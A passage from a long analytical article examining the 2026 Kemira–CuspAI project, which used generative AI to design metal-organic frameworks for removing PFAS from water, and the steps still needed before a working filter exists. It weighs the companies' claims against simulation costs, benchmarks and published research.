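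The most specific account of CuspAI's models is a March 2025 article in The Economist, excerpted by Human Progress. CuspAI had started from Llama, Meta's family of openly available language models, and trained it further on materials science data, ranging from quantum-mechanical simulations to papers on how to make materials. The resulting model had between 5 and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), which is small for a language model. At two bytes per parameter, 8 billion parameters take up 16 gigabytes, which fits on a single graphics processor.

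Welling described a broader system to Kahn in the same month. CuspAI was using several models, each optimising a different aspect of a material, and was building an AI agent to coordinate them. Eventually a researcher would state the desired properties in plain English and receive a recipe. The two accounts are compatible if the Llama-based model was one of these models, but CuspAI has not explained how they fit together. In 2026 it introduced MIRA, a platform for generation, simulation, planning synthesis routes and coordinating experiments, according to North American Clean Energy's *CuspAI Launches ‘AI Materials Foundry’ a Global Network to Accelerate Breakthrough Discoveries*.

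CuspAI has emphasised designs that chemists can make. Chemists had criticised earlier AI projects on this point, including Google DeepMind's GNoME, which proposed 380,000 stable materials in 2023. In March 2025 CuspAI was still trying to develop a model to predict how easily a company could manufacture a given material. By September, Edwards was telling Kahn that CuspAI had "synthesis-aware generative AI models". CuspAI does not appear to have published the share of its designs that chemists succeeded in making.

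### A generator that estimates its own confidence

CuspAI's staff have made some of their research public. In May 2026 two CuspAI researchers, one of them Welling, and two academic colleagues published *Flowing with Confidence* (de Kruiff, Coscia and colleagues, 2026), which presents a way to tell which outputs of a flow model are likely to be bad. The paper points out that checking one generated material can take days of computing or weeks in a laboratory, so it helps to discard bad ones early.

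An ordinary flow model outputs a velocity at each step from noise to structure, but no estimate of how uncertain that velocity is. A common remedy is to train ten networks and measure how much their results differ, which takes ten times as much computation.

De Kruiff and colleagues instead train one network whose weights carry some random noise. A small additional network learns how large the noise should be for each input, and training tends to make it larger where the right velocity is hard to determine. The computer doesn't draw random samples of this noise. It calculates how the noise spreads from layer to layer, so that each step yields both an average velocity μₜ and a variance σₜ². The structure then moves by

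xₜ₊Δₜ = xₜ + μₜ·Δt,

and one version of the score adds up the uncertainty along the whole path:

score = Σ ‖σₜ‖·Δt.

A low score means the network's uncertainty was fairly low throughout. Generating a sample this way takes about as much computation as with an ordinary flow model.

The researchers tried the method on a simple two-dimensional pattern, on images of handwritten digits and on inorganic crystals. Keeping only the samples with good scores gave clearer digits and more stable crystals. They could also go back to the point where the model's output became set on a particular result and steer it towards another.

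This could help with frameworks too, although inorganic crystals usually have far fewer atoms in the unit cell than frameworks do. But the score measures the generator's confidence in a structure, not whether the structure will adsorb anything. Confidence may well be highest for structures close to the training data, so selecting by score would favour minor variations on known frameworks. *Flowing with Confidence* appeared in the same month as the PFAS announcement and does not deal with PFAS, so it is better evidence of the staff's expertise than of how they designed Kemira's materials.

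### kUPS

CuspAI released its simulation software, kUPS, under an open-source licence in April 2026. Outsiders can freely examine, use and modify the code, but they can't examine the company's framework generator. According to CuspAI's *kUPS* (2026), the software can run molecular dynamics and Monte Carlo simulations and find low-energy arrangements of a structure's atoms. It works with classical force fields and machine-learned ones, such as Meta's UMA.

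Speed was the main purpose. A molecular simulation runs in many small steps, and each depends on the result of the one before, so the computer cannot calculate them all at once. This means a single small simulation leaves most of a graphics processor idle. CuspAI's *Handbook* describes how to avoid this by running thousands of independent simulations side by side as one large calculation. The approach suits screening because each framework is a separate problem. However, the program has to fix the size of its data tables before it starts, and if too many atoms come close together, it has to stop, enlarge the tables and resume.

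CuspAI published two benchmarks. In the first, on carbon dioxide, kUPS had 49 times the throughput of RASPA, an established program for simulating adsorption. But kUPS ran on a graphics processor and RASPA on a single core of an ordinary processor. A server with 64 cores can run 64 copies of RASPA at once, and if they did not slow each other down, it would have about 1.3 times the throughput of kUPS on the graphics processor. The figure of 49 is accurate for that test, but it does not mean that a laboratory switching to kUPS could screen 49 times as many frameworks for the same money.

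Another program, gRASPA, moved this kind of simulation to graphics processors in 2024, before kUPS did, according to a description on the website of LAMMPS, a third simulation program. gRASPA's developers also compared it with ordinary processors running one step at a time. A test of kUPS against gRASPA on the same hardware would be more informative.

In the second benchmark, kUPS ran molecular dynamics with 1.8 times the throughput of ASE, a widely used Python toolkit. At that rate, a simulation that takes nine days with ASE would take five with kUPS. A smaller gain is expected here if both programs use the same force field on the same kind of processor, because calculating the forces takes most of the time and better software around that calculation can save only part of the rest.

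Even with the larger speed-up, simulating an entire design space is still impossible. A set of 300 trillion frameworks would take about 4,000 years on a million graphics processors, compared with 200,000 years on a million cores without the speed-up.

The ready-made adsorption program in kUPS is also designed for gases. CuspAI's *Packaged Simulations* lists carbon dioxide, methane, water and nitrogen among the molecules it can handle, and treats all of them as rigid. In a standard Monte Carlo simulation of this type, the computer accepts the insertion of a molecule with probability

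P = min{1, [fV/((N + 1)kT)]·exp(−ΔU/kT)},

where V is the volume of the simulated block, N the number of molecules already in it, ΔU the change in energy, T the temperature and k Boltzmann's constant. The quantity f, the fugacity, is the pressure of the gas corrected for the attraction and repulsion between its molecules. The kUPS program works it out from a formula for real gases.

Such a formula doesn't work for PFOS dissolved in water. The simulation would instead need the free energy of the charged molecule in solution, which is much harder to calculate. Inserting a long molecule into a pore full of water would also almost always make atoms overlap, so the simulation would reject nearly every attempt. Researchers can build other simulations from the components of kUPS, which include flexible bonds and electrical forces, so it could still be used to study PFAS. But the carbon dioxide benchmark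 is weak evidence of how fast or accurate it would be for them.

### SkyVault

CuspAI's main example of a project completed before its work for Kemira is SkyVault, which was for carbon capture. The company says SkyVault went from a generated design to laboratory validation in six months. If the material captured carbon dioxide as predicted, that result would meet the first half of Welling's definition of success.

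CuspAI does not appear to have published the crystal structure, the predicted uptake or any measurements, so "laboratory validation" could mean several things. Chemists might have confirmed by X-ray diffraction that they had made the intended crystal, as with most of the AI-generated frameworks in the previous section. They might have measured carbon dioxide uptake in dry gas, or in humid air over many cycles, which is the test that matters for carbon capture. Boyd and colleagues' frameworks are better evidence that a computer search can find a working adsorbent, because the predictions and measurements for them are public.

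Edwards told Kahn in September 2025 that CuspAI had already shown it could go from a customer's request to a new material that met the specification within six months, a process that usually takes perhaps a decade. This claim may be based on SkyVault. He thought the time might fall to one or two months within two years.

### Kemira's business and its interest in PFAS

Kemira, based in Helsinki and listed on the stock exchange there, sells chemicals to waterworks, paper mills and other industries that use a lot of water. It had revenue of €2.8 billion in 2025 and about 4,900 employees. Its traditional products for waterworks include iron and aluminium salts, which make fine dirt clump together so that it settles or can be filtered out. These salts remove little dissolved PFAS.

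Kemira has good reason to want more water business. In its report for the third quarter of 2025, Kemira (2025) blames a fall in revenue largely on weak demand, especially from the pulp and paper industry. Revenue from water treatment also fell slightly, but demand from municipal waterworks was stable. Operating profit before depreciation and one-off items was 23.1 percent of revenue in the water business, compared with 13.6 percent in packaging and hygiene. Kemira's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) sets a long-term aim of doubling water-related revenue through acquisitions and growth in the existing business, and calls activated carbon a key area for growth.

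Kemira is entering the carbon business through the reactivation of spent carbon and has announced two plants.

| | Helsingborg, Sweden | Tarragona, Spain |
|---|---|---|
| Status when announced | final investment approval, 2025 | planned, February 2026 |
| Expected start | second half of 2027 | end of 2029 |
| Main customers | Nordic countries | Spain and Portugal |

The Helsingborg plant will be the first of its kind in the Nordic countries. The Tarragona plant would cost about €20 million and still depends on a final investment decision and environmental permits, according to Kemira (2026). The company expects tighter rules on PFAS to increase demand.

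A better adsorbent could help this business or take customers away from it. If a metal-organic framework replaced carbon, waterworks would have less carbon to reactivate, and Kemira's furnaces could not process the new material. At 800 °C its organic linkers would decompose and the crystal would collapse, so operators would have to wash the PFAS off with a solvent or replace the material. The new material would suit Kemira's business better if water passed through carbon first. The carbon would remove most of the organic matter and the longer-chain PFAS, and a smaller bed of the new material would capture PFBS and GenX. Kemira would then have two products to sell to the same waterworks.

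The risk to Kemira's investment is small, because the Tarragona plant would cost less than 1 percent of a year's revenue and any framework would take years to reach the market. A company that already collects and treats spent filter material from waterworks would also be well placed to sell them a new material.

### The agreement

Kemira and CuspAI announced their partnership on 9 July 2025, two months before CuspAI's Series A. Kemira (2025) wrote that the partnership would initially focus on "in silico development", meaning the design of molecules and formulations by computer. The first project would be removing PFAS from water, and work on other materials might follow. Kemira also wanted its own staff to learn to work with AI.

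The announcement contained no price and no schedule for laboratory work. The companies did not say which PFAS they would target, how well a new material would have to perform, or who would own the designs. CuspAI usually keeps part of the rights and collects royalties. Such royalties would add to the price of any filter material that Kemira eventually sold, but it is not public whether Kemira agreed to those terms.

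According to the announcement, materials discovery can take up to a decade, and AI could shorten it to "as little as six months". The comparison overstates AI's advantage if the decade includes making a material, testing it and working out how to produce it, while the six months cover only the design. In September, Edwards made a stronger version of the claim, in which the result was a material that met the customer's specification. A project that begins with computer-based design can complete its first phase on time before anyone has made the material.

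Starting on the computer also delays making and testing materials, the most valuable part of CuspAI's loop. Simulations of PFAS in water are so unreliable that data from the first few dozen frameworks chemists make and test in realistic water, including the failures, could improve the models more than millions of further simulations with the same errors.

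## The six-month project and the announcement of May 2026

When Kemira and CuspAI announced their results on 21 May 2026, they had completed the computer design work that their July 2025 agreement had planned as the first step. They reported no synthesis or laboratory measurements, so the designs and the candidates chosen from them are predictions.

### Kemira's brief

Kemira asked for materials that could remove specific PFAS from water at concentrations below one part per billion. According to Kemira, the chemistry also had to be stable in water, environmentally compatible, possible to synthesise and cost-effective. One part per billion is the only number in the published brief. The companies have given no target price, no minimum filter life and no limit on how much metal may dissolve.

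One part per billion is 1,000 parts per trillion, which is 250 times the American limit for PFOS, 100 times the American limit for GenX, and ten times the EU limit for the sum of 20 PFAS. A material that lowered PFAS only to just under one part per billion would be useless to most waterworks with a PFAS problem.

But as worded, the brief probably describes how dilute the PFAS are when the material has to capture them. Polluted drinking-water sources often contain tens or hundreds of parts per trillion. Read this way, the target is harder and more realistic than most laboratory tests of frameworks, which start at parts per million. The phrase also has no lower bound, so it includes 4 parts per trillion. The brief doesn't specify what concentration may remain in the treated water, so a design could meet it without meeting the American limits. ChemXplore's *Kemira and CuspAI design AI‑generated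 PFAS‑removal materials* gives the target as "sub-ppb/parts-per-trillion", but Kemira mentions parts per trillion only when it describes the American limits.

A 2025 laboratory result shows how far apart the two standards can be. Patel (2025) describes a framework that glows when it detects PFOA and captures 99 percent of it within minutes from water containing 50 parts per billion. That leaves 0.5 parts per billion, or 125 times the American limit for PFOA. Meeting the limit would take 99.992 percent removal. A filter bed can remove more PFOA than a single tube of the same powder because the water keeps meeting fresh adsorbent as it flows down, so the result doesn't rule the material out, but it also doesn't show that the material could meet the limit at a waterworks.

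The other criteria restrict the chemistry. Cost depends heavily on the linker, and stability in water depends largely on how strongly the metal binds it. The requirement to be "environmentally compatible" could rule out toxic metals and perhaps some fluorinated linkers. Linkers with trifluoromethyl groups might attract the tails of PFAS, but under the OECD's 2021 definition a molecule with such a group is usually a PFAS itself. A filter that slowly released these linkers would add to the pollution it was meant to remove. Fluorine attached directly to a benzene ring, as in the fluorinated UiO-66 that Sini, Bourgeois and colleagues made, doesn't make a molecule a PFAS under that definition.

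Kemira's research chief, Sampo Lahtinen, says the two teams made sure that every candidate "was evaluated against real industrial requirements". This is an advantage over much academic screening, in which researchers often rank materials by adsorption first and consider price and stability last. Kemira knows what waterworks pay for carbon and what they will accept in their tanks. A computer can easily check some of these requirements, such as whether a metal is toxic or a linker is for sale, but others, such as the cost of producing a new framework by the tonne, are hard to estimate before anyone has made the material.

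### From more than 5,000 designs to about 20

CuspAI delivered more than 5,000 framework designs, each with property data for three PFAS (PFOS, PFBS and GenX). Kemira calls the data "full" in one passage but does not list the properties. They could include binding energy, capacity, the width of the pore openings or a score for how easy the framework would be to make.

The number of pairs gives a rough idea of how thorough the calculations could have been. If each pair took one graphics processor a day, about 80 processors could have finished the work in six months, which a company like CuspAI could easily afford. Umbrella sampling, the method that yields a real free energy of binding, would have needed about 2,000 processors for the full six months, assuming 25 distances for each pair and a day for each distance. CuspAI more likely used faster, less accurate methods for most of the designs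 and perhaps saved the slower ones for the finalists.

The companies then kept about one design in 250. With three target molecules, the choice depends on what one is trying to optimise. Take two invented designs, with affinities in litres per gram:

| | PFOS | PFBS | GenX | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design A | 400 | 20 | 30 | 150 |
| Design B | 150 | 60 | 50 | 87 |

Design A has the better average. In the hypothetical filter bed from the first section, a material with an affinity of 200 litres per gram lasts 100,000 bed volumes, so GenX would break through design A after 15,000 bed volumes and design B after 25,000. A waterworks that has to meet a GenX limit should choose B. If EPA withdraws that limit and only PFOS matters, A is the better choice, because it would last 200,000 bed volumes and B 75,000. Kemira and CuspAI have not said how much weight they gave each of the three molecules,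 or how they traded affinity against cost and stability.

Selecting the designs with the best predictions also favours designs whose binding is overestimated. Suppose the true binding energies of the 5,000 designs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 6 kilojoules per mole, and the prediction errors are independent and just as large. The 20 best predictions would then average about 25 kilojoules per mole stronger than the typical design, and about half of that would be error. The finalists' binding strength K would be roughly 160 times lower than predicted but still roughly 160 times higher than the typical design's, so under these assumptions the selection would be well worth making despite the inflated predictions.

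The project also produced what Kemira calls "new functional group chemistries", which it thinks could lead to a broader range of adsorbents. Functional groups, such as the positively charged ones on an ion-exchange resin, are small sets of atoms that give a molecule a particular chemical behaviour. If one of the new groups also binds PFAS when attached to a plastic bead, Kemira could use it without manufacturing a new crystal, which might be the shortest route to a product.

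Whether a chemical group will work in another material depends on why it works in the first. Zhang and colleagues kept four frameworks from their screening for PFBA. In two of them, Fe-CFA-6 and aluminium fumarate, the binding came mainly from hydrogen bonds between the molecule's head and oxygen atoms in the framework. In the other two, BUT-55 and ZnCID-25, it came mainly from the close fit between the molecule and the pore. A group that forms hydrogen bonds might work on other solids, but a close fit would be lost outside the crystal. The hydrogen bonds may also be weaker or absent in water, because the calculation used the neutral acid and PFBA loses its hydrogen there.

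### What "300 trillion" means

Kemira says in the announcement that the project "explored a design space" of about 300 trillion possible structures, and elsewhere that CuspAI's platform designed the frameworks by "searching" that many. It also says that a "record amount of structures was evaluated", but does not give the number.

Some of the trade press combined these statements. WaterWorld's *Kemira and CuspAI use generative AI to develop new PFAS removal materials* reports that the project "evaluated" roughly 300 trillion structures, and ChemXplore writes in its summary that CuspAI "screened" them. Warmington (2026) writes in *Kemira in PFAS removal first* that the platform created a design space of that size, which is closer to the likely meaning because whoever sets the building rules also determines how many structures those rules allow. In October, BusinessGreen's *How Kemira is harnessing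 AI to help remove 'forever chemicals'* (2026) still used the word "explore".

CuspAI could not have screened 300 trillion structures in six months if screening means calculating how well each one adsorbs PFAS. It would have had to process about 19 million structures every second, which would require 19 million processors running for the whole six months even if each structure took only one second of processor time. One second is far too short, since simulating carbon dioxide, a much easier molecule than PFOS, can take hours for a single framework.

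A weaker evaluation would be possible. A neural network that scored 1,000 frameworks a second would need 19,000 processors for six months, which is expensive but conceivable. A simple formula that added up one number for each net, node and linker might take a millionth of a second per framework, so 19 processors would be enough. But the formula would not account for the shape of the pore that the parts form together, and that shape is much of the reason for designing a framework.

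The computer can also reject structures in bulk. The invented library in the section on generative AI had 1,200 nets, 500 nodes and 1,000 linkers, with two node positions and two linker positions to fill in each net. Suppose that a chemist or a program checks each entry for price, toxicity and stability and keeps 300 nets, 100 nodes and 200 linkers. The number of combinations falls from 300 trillion to

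300 × 100² × 200² = 1.2 × 10¹¹,

or 120 billion. Only 2,700 checks have eliminated 99.96 percent of the design space. This is one way in which Kemira's industrial criteria could have shaped the search from the beginning, and it would cost almost nothing.

For the remainder, the computer can work in rounds, as MOFA does, simulating a few thousand frameworks each time and using the results to steer the generator towards better ones. Ten rounds of 5,000 simulations would cover 50,000 frameworks, or one in six billion of the original space. Simulating carbon dioxide can take six hours per framework, and at that rate about 70 processor cores could finish all 50,000 in six months. Simulating PFAS in water would take far more computing per framework, but the number of frameworks would be manageable.

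Such a small sample can be enough because a search doesn't need to find the very best framework. If the computer picked 50,000 frameworks entirely at random, the chance that at least one belonged to the best ten-thousandth would be

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3 percent.

That best ten-thousandth contains 30 billion frameworks, so the search would have found one good design among many that were as good or better. The chance would be the same in a design space of 3,000 trillion. The quality of the result therefore depends much less on the size of the space than on how many frameworks the computer simulated, how accurate the simulations were and how well the model learned from them.

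The total of 300 trillion is easier to explain if CuspAI combined nodes, linkers and nets according to fixed rules, perhaps with some linkers proposed by a generative model. A model that places every atom freely has no natural list of possible outputs to count. Coyne (2026), in *CuspAI*, describes a mixed system of this kind, in which AI agents search a private database, generate new candidates and simulate how well they perform and whether chemists can make them. Coyne, who works for Kleiner Perkins, an investor in CuspAI, does not say which of these steps produced Kemira's designs.

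It is also unclear what the "record" was. Lee and colleagues had already searched more than 100 trillion possible frameworks for methane storage in 2021, and anyone can enlarge a design space by adding linkers to the library. If the record refers to detailed calculations, 5,000 designs would fall well short, since Boyd and colleagues screened more than 325,000 frameworks for carbon dioxide. The number of designs CuspAI evaluated lies somewhere between 5,000 and 300 trillion.

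### What the companies withheld

Kemira and CuspAI have not published the structures of any candidates. Outsiders don't know which metals, linkers or nets the candidates contain, so they can't repeat the calculations or check whether the designs differ much from known frameworks. The companies also have not released the predicted affinities and capacities, or any comparison with activated carbon or ion-exchange resin.

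The conditions assumed in the predictions are also missing. A prediction for pure water might not hold for river water with sulfate, calcium and natural organic matter. The accuracy of the predictions would also depend on whether CuspAI treated the PFAS as charged ions, as they are in water, or as neutral acids, as several published screenings have done. Even a full table of affinities would be hard to interpret without an estimate of the error, because modest errors in energy become large errors in predicted filter life.

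The selection rule also matters because it affects how similar the 20 candidates are, and therefore the chance that at least one works. If each has a 10 percent chance of working, and those chances are independent, the probability that at least one works is about 88 percent. If all 20 are variations on one framework and either all work or all fail, it is 10 percent. The companies have not said how much the candidates differ, although they could do so without identifying any of them.

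Zhang and colleagues published much more about their search two months earlier. They named the four frameworks that remained from 18,559, gave the threshold for each step and printed the energies for the last six, including the two they rejected, but they offer their full data only on request. Two of the five researchers work for Matlantis, which supplies the machine-learned force field they used, so commercial involvement did not prevent them from showing where the first ranking had gone wrong. They had less reason for secrecy, however, because all of their frameworks had already been published.

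Kemira doesn't say why it is withholding the data, but it has an obvious commercial reason. In Europe, a company generally can't patent a material that it has already made public, and in the United States it must file within a year of disclosure. Competitors might also use a list of 20 structures to find a cheaper variant that the patent did not cover. Patent offices usually publish applications 18 months after the first filing. If the companies filed around the time of the announcement, the first structures could become public in late 2027.

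This is a good reason for keeping the structures secret, but a weaker one for withholding all evidence that the method works. CuspAI could have predicted the uptake of PFOS, PFBS and GenX by known frameworks such as NU-1000 and UiO-66, and compared the results with published measurements, without revealing anything about the new designs. There are hardly any measurements at parts-per-trillion concentrations, so the comparison would have been incomplete, but it would have given outsiders a first idea of the method's errors.

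The first phase did not require laboratory results, so their absence needs no such explanation. Some coverage obscured that absence. Pollution Solutions' *AI-designed materials could transform PFAS removal from drinking water* (2026) introduces the materials as "capable of removing" PFAS at trace concentrations. Kemira's own headline is more careful, referring only to "promising potential".

### The six months

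Kemira says the project shortened a discovery process from years to six months. The July 2025 partnership announcement had already mentioned six months as a timeframe AI could make possible, though not as a deadline for this project.

The announcement came more than ten months after the agreement of 9 July 2025. Kemira has not said when the six months started or ended. The other four months might have gone into writing the brief, preparing data or reviewing the results, which would be normal in an industrial project.

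It is also unclear what the six months should be compared with. If a chemist takes three weeks to make and test one framework, 20 would take a little over a year and 5,000 nearly 300 years. A laboratory without AI would have chosen a few dozen frameworks based on experience and published work, or drawn up a list by ordinary screening of known structures, rather than try all 5,000. Coyne writes that the search "would have taken years" without CuspAI, but does not say which of these alternatives he means.

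The project's advantage over ordinary screening would have to come mainly from its designs. Screening a database can identify a good framework that chemists already know how to make, which saves a lot of work later. Generating new frameworks gives access to pores that nobody has made and to patents on the materials, but the synthesis is more likely to fail. For Kemira, the patents may be almost as important as the adsorption, because it would be hard to keep competitors from copying a framework that has been in the literature for ten years.

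### The claim to be first

Kemira says this was the first commercial partnership to use generative AI "end-to-end" to design new materials that clean up PFAS. Here "end-to-end" can cover the design steps from Kemira's requirements to a short list of candidates, but not synthesis, testing or production. CuspAI normally describes its method as a loop of generation, simulation and experiment, but the announcement covers only generation and simulation.

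Academic groups have used AI in a fuller sense. In the University of Chicago's *AI-assisted molecular engineering to detect and remove water contaminants*, a team from the university and Argonne National Laboratory aims to screen thousands of molecules by computer, use the results to design and synthesise new ones that remove PFAS, and test them in the laboratory. MIT J-WAFS's *Machine learning-guided ligand design of PolyMOC gels for PFAS removal* describes using machine learning to design gels that contain tiny platinum-based cages. The researchers divide the organic part of each cage into three sections and list possible building blocks for each, so their design space is a small version of the one for frameworks. UW-Madison's *Researchers harness machine learning to discover membranes that remove forever chemicals* describes a search for filter membranes in which Ying Li checked the machine-learning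 model with molecular simulations.

None of these projects contradicts the claim, because none is a commercial partnership and they use machine learning, not necessarily generative AI, to guide or screen designs. Kemira acknowledges that academic groups and technology companies had explored AI for screening materials. It does not mention that researchers were also using generative models to design metal-organic frameworks before the partnership produced any results. Duan and colleagues reviewed this work in August 2025. The new part may be the use of such models for a paying customer with a PFAS problem.

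The closest commercial predecessor is Orbital Materials, which Jonathan Godwin, a former Google DeepMind engineer, founded in 2022. According to Dezeen's *Orbital Materials combines ChatGPT with physics to invent "transformational materials"*, the company's model started from a random cloud of atoms and refined it until the structure matched a written request, such as one for a material that adsorbs carbon dioxide well. The company's first targets included removing harmful chemicals from the environment, but the article does not mention PFAS.

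Xatoms, a start-up in Toronto, also does similar work. BetaKit's *With $3-million pre-seed round, Xatoms launches pilot projects to purify water* reports that it uses AI and quantum chemistry to find photocatalysts, which purify water when exposed to light. U of T Magazine's *She Designed a Water-Purifying Molecule at 17* adds that the company makes the most promising ones as powders in its own laboratory and tests them. Xatoms had gone a step further than Kemira and CuspAI had reported in May, but its materials break pollutants down instead of adsorbing them.

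The claim to be first is plausible in its narrow form, because there is no well-known earlier case of a company using generative AI to design a PFAS adsorbent for a customer. That is weak evidence, since companies can run such projects without announcing them, and a failed one would probably never become public. Kemira also says that no earlier collaboration had delivered candidates "at this scale and speed". Under that condition, a competitor that had designed and successfully tested a single PFAS adsorbent a year earlier might not count.

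## From about 20 candidates to a filter

Neither Kemira nor CuspAI appears to have reported since May 2026 that anyone has made or tested one of the candidates. Kemira's *January-June 2026 Half-Year Financial Report* (2026), published on 17 July, has one short paragraph on the project, which says that the work "is now advancing to a development and testing phase". That is almost exactly what the May announcement said, and the report gives no result, laboratory partner or date. The headline and summary of BusinessGreen's October interview with Sampo Lahtinen cover the design search and mention no laboratory work.

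This silence is only weak evidence of trouble, because six months is a short time to make and properly test a new framework, and the companies may still be waiting to file patents.

Kemira can afford the laboratory stage. It spent €27.7 million on research and development in the first half of 2026, and a team of ten chemists might cost €2 million a year, less than 4 percent of its research spending at that rate. Building a factory for an unproven material would be a harder decision. Kemira issued a profit warning in June after the war in Iran raised its costs, and it cut more than 130 jobs in the second quarter. In its water business, operating profit before depreciation and one-off items fell to 17.4 percent of revenue, from 22.9 percent a year earlier. Kemira is still spending on growth in water, but largely through acquisitions. It bought or agreed to buy three water-treatment businesses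 in the first half of the year (Kemira, 2026).

### Making the crystals and keeping them intact

For each candidate, chemists first need the linker. If no supplier sells it, they make it themselves, often in several steps. They then look for a solvent, temperature and acidity at which the linker and the metal crystallise in the intended structure. To check the result, they compare its X-ray diffraction pattern with the one calculated from the design.

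The zirconium nodes and linkers of NU-1000, the framework that did well on PFBS, can also form NU-901, a different crystal without the wide channels. Batches of NU-1000 often contained some NU-901 until chemists refined the recipe. Even the right crystal can differ from the design. Neutron diffraction showed that about one linker in ten was missing from ordinary samples of UiO-66. These gaps might help capture PFAS, because the charged heads can bind where a linker is missing, but a simulation of the perfect crystal would not predict this effect.

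The crystal then has to survive in water for months or years. UiO-66 is stable in pure water, but phosphate binds to its zirconium nodes so strongly that it can push the linkers off, and the framework breaks down in the phosphate buffers that biologists use. Waterworks that add phosphate to protect their pipes usually do so after the filters, so a filter bed would be exposed only to the small amount in the raw water, though that exposure would be daily.

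Very slow dissolution can add up too. If each litre of water dissolved 1 milligram of framework, the hypothetical bed from the first section would lose 100 of its 500 kilograms over the 100,000 cubic metres it treats. The developers therefore need to measure dissolved linker as well as metal, and for much longer than a day.

### From powder to granules

Chemists usually obtain frameworks as powders with grains of a few micrometres or less, and water hardly flows through a deep bed of such a powder. For slow flow through a bed of round grains, the pressure drop per metre is approximately

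ΔP/L = 180·μ·v·(1 − e)²/(e³·d²),

where μ is the viscosity of water, v the flow rate per unit of bed area, e the fraction of the bed that is empty space and d the grain diameter. With grains of 1 millimetre, 40 percent empty space and a flow of 10 metres per hour, a typical speed for a carbon filter, the pressure drop is about 0.03 bar per metre. With grains of 1 micrometre it is a million times higher, or about 28,000 bar per metre.

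The manufacturer therefore has to press the powder into granules or glue it together with a binder. Pressing can damage the crystals. In one set of tests, the copper framework HKUST-1 lost part of its crystal structure under pressure, while UiO-66 barely changed. A binder avoids high pressure but takes up room and can block pores. If it makes up a fifth of the weight and blocks no pores, the granules have a fifth less affinity per gram than the powder. The granules also have to withstand rubbing against each other during backwashing, when operators pump water up through the bed to flush out trapped dirt.

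Larger grains also slow adsorption, so "ultrafast" uptake by a powder is a poor guide to how much contact time a filter needs. The time a molecule needs to diffuse to the centre of a grain grows with the square of the diameter, so in the simplest case a grain 1,000 times wider takes a million times longer to fill. MIP-206-OH removed PFOA from a laboratory tube in 30 seconds, and a million times that is almost a year. A real granule should fill faster because molecules can move through the gaps between its crystals, and a bed can work well while only the outer part of each granule is in use.

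### Column tests with dilute PFAS

A column test simulates a filter bed at small scale. Researchers pump polluted water through a tube of granules and measure PFAS at the outlet until the PFAS break through. For Kemira's three targets, the water should contain PFOS, PFBS and GenX together at tens of parts per trillion, along with sulfate, calcium and natural organic matter.

At full size, such a test is slow. With ten minutes' contact, 100,000 bed volumes take about 1.9 years. Engineers shorten it by grinding the adsorbent into smaller grains and pumping faster, in what they call a rapid small-scale column test. They scale the contact time t by

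t_small = t_large·(d_small/d_large)²⁻ˣ,

where X is 0 if molecules diffuse equally fast in small and large grains, and 1 if diffusion slows in proportion to grain size. With grains of 0.1 millimetres instead of 1, the contact time falls from ten minutes to 6 seconds if X is 0, and to one minute if X is 1. The same 100,000 bed volumes then take 7 days or 69 days. Nobody knows the right X for a new material in advance, so at least one slower column has to run alongside.

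The rapid test has two relevant weaknesses. Natural organic matter has less time to clog the pores, so the test often overestimates how long an adsorbent will last. Also, grinding a granule of glued crystals doesn't make the crystals themselves smaller, so the scaling rule fails if diffusion inside them is the slow step.

Each stage needs much more material than the last. The figures below assume 500 kilograms of adsorbent per cubic metre of bed and, except in the batch and rapid tests, ten minutes' contact.

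| Stage | Adsorbent needed | Time for 100,000 bed volumes |
|---|---|---|
| Batch test in a tube | a few milligrams | does not apply |
| Rapid column of 1 millilitre | 0.5 grams | 1 to 10 weeks |
| Pilot column, 5 centimetres wide and 1 metre deep | about 1 kilogram | 1.9 years |
| Waterworks treating 50,000 cubic metres a day | about 170 tonnes | 1.9 years |

Waterworks generally want pilot results from their own water before they buy. In late 2019, the Orange County Water District in California began testing carbons, resins and newer adsorbents in columns fed with local groundwater. Its first large PFAS treatment plant, in Yorba Linda, opened about two years later with ion-exchange resin. It could open that quickly because suppliers could already deliver the resin by the truckload.

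### Washing, reuse and destruction

A framework costs more than carbon, so its prospects depend heavily on reuse. If PCN-999 kept losing capacity at the rate seen in laboratory reuse tests, it would have about 73 percent of its capacity left after 50 washes. Yang and Yu's iron framework wore out faster.

Most of these tests used methanol, which is toxic and flammable, so few waterworks would want to handle it by the tonne. But at the former air force base in New Hampshire where Woodard and colleagues compared resin with carbon, a full-size plant washes its resin on site with brine and solvent. It distils off the solvent for reuse and collects the PFAS from the remaining liquid on a much smaller bed.

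Washing also makes the PFAS easier to destroy. The hypothetical bed holds 2 grams of PFOS in its 500 kilograms of adsorbent. If 10 cubic metres of liquid washed all of it off, the liquid would contain 200 parts per billion of PFOS, 10,000 times the concentration in the original water. Treating 10 cubic metres of this concentrate is far cheaper than treating 100,000 cubic metres of water by the same method.

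Without that last step, PFAS taken out of water can end up in another waste stream, as AZoCleantech's *Novel Defluorination Technique Offers Path to Detoxify Persistent Forever Chemicals* (2026) warns. Spent resin is usually incinerated, and a framework could be too, but that would leave metal oxide in the ash and the operator would lose an expensive material. Webster (2026), in *Can Chemistry Finally Help Destroy Forever Chemicals?*, also notes that incineration and electrochemical oxidation often need harsh conditions or struggle to remove all the fluorine.

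Webster instead describes milling PFAS with potassium phosphate salts, without a solvent. The mechanical energy drives a reaction in which the phosphate attacks the carbon-fluorine bonds, and the fluorine ends up as potassium fluoride, which industry can reuse. The method works on PFOA, PFOS and the non-stick plastic PTFE. But milling 500 kilograms of framework from a spent filter bed to destroy 2 grams of PFOS would make little sense, so the PFAS would still have to come off the framework first.

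Other methods work on liquids and could treat the washings, or sometimes replace the filter. The Swiss company Oxyle has completed a groundwater pilot at a construction site in Switzerland, according to *Oxyle Makes On-Site PFAS Destruction Cost-Effective*. *Oxyle Selected for Up to €12.5 Million in EU Funding* reports that the European Innovation Council has selected the company for up to that amount to scale up its technology. If on-site destruction becomes cheap, a framework that releases its PFAS easily will be worth more than one that only holds them tightly. But the strong binding that keeps PFOS at a few parts per trillion also makes it harder to wash off.

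### CALF-20 and production by the tonne

The Royal Society of Chemistry says many science-based companies fail when they move from a prototype to a commercial product. Two of the young companies it has chosen for a PFAS mentoring programme, Pure Capture Innovations and Nanofinity, are developing materials to filter PFAS from water.

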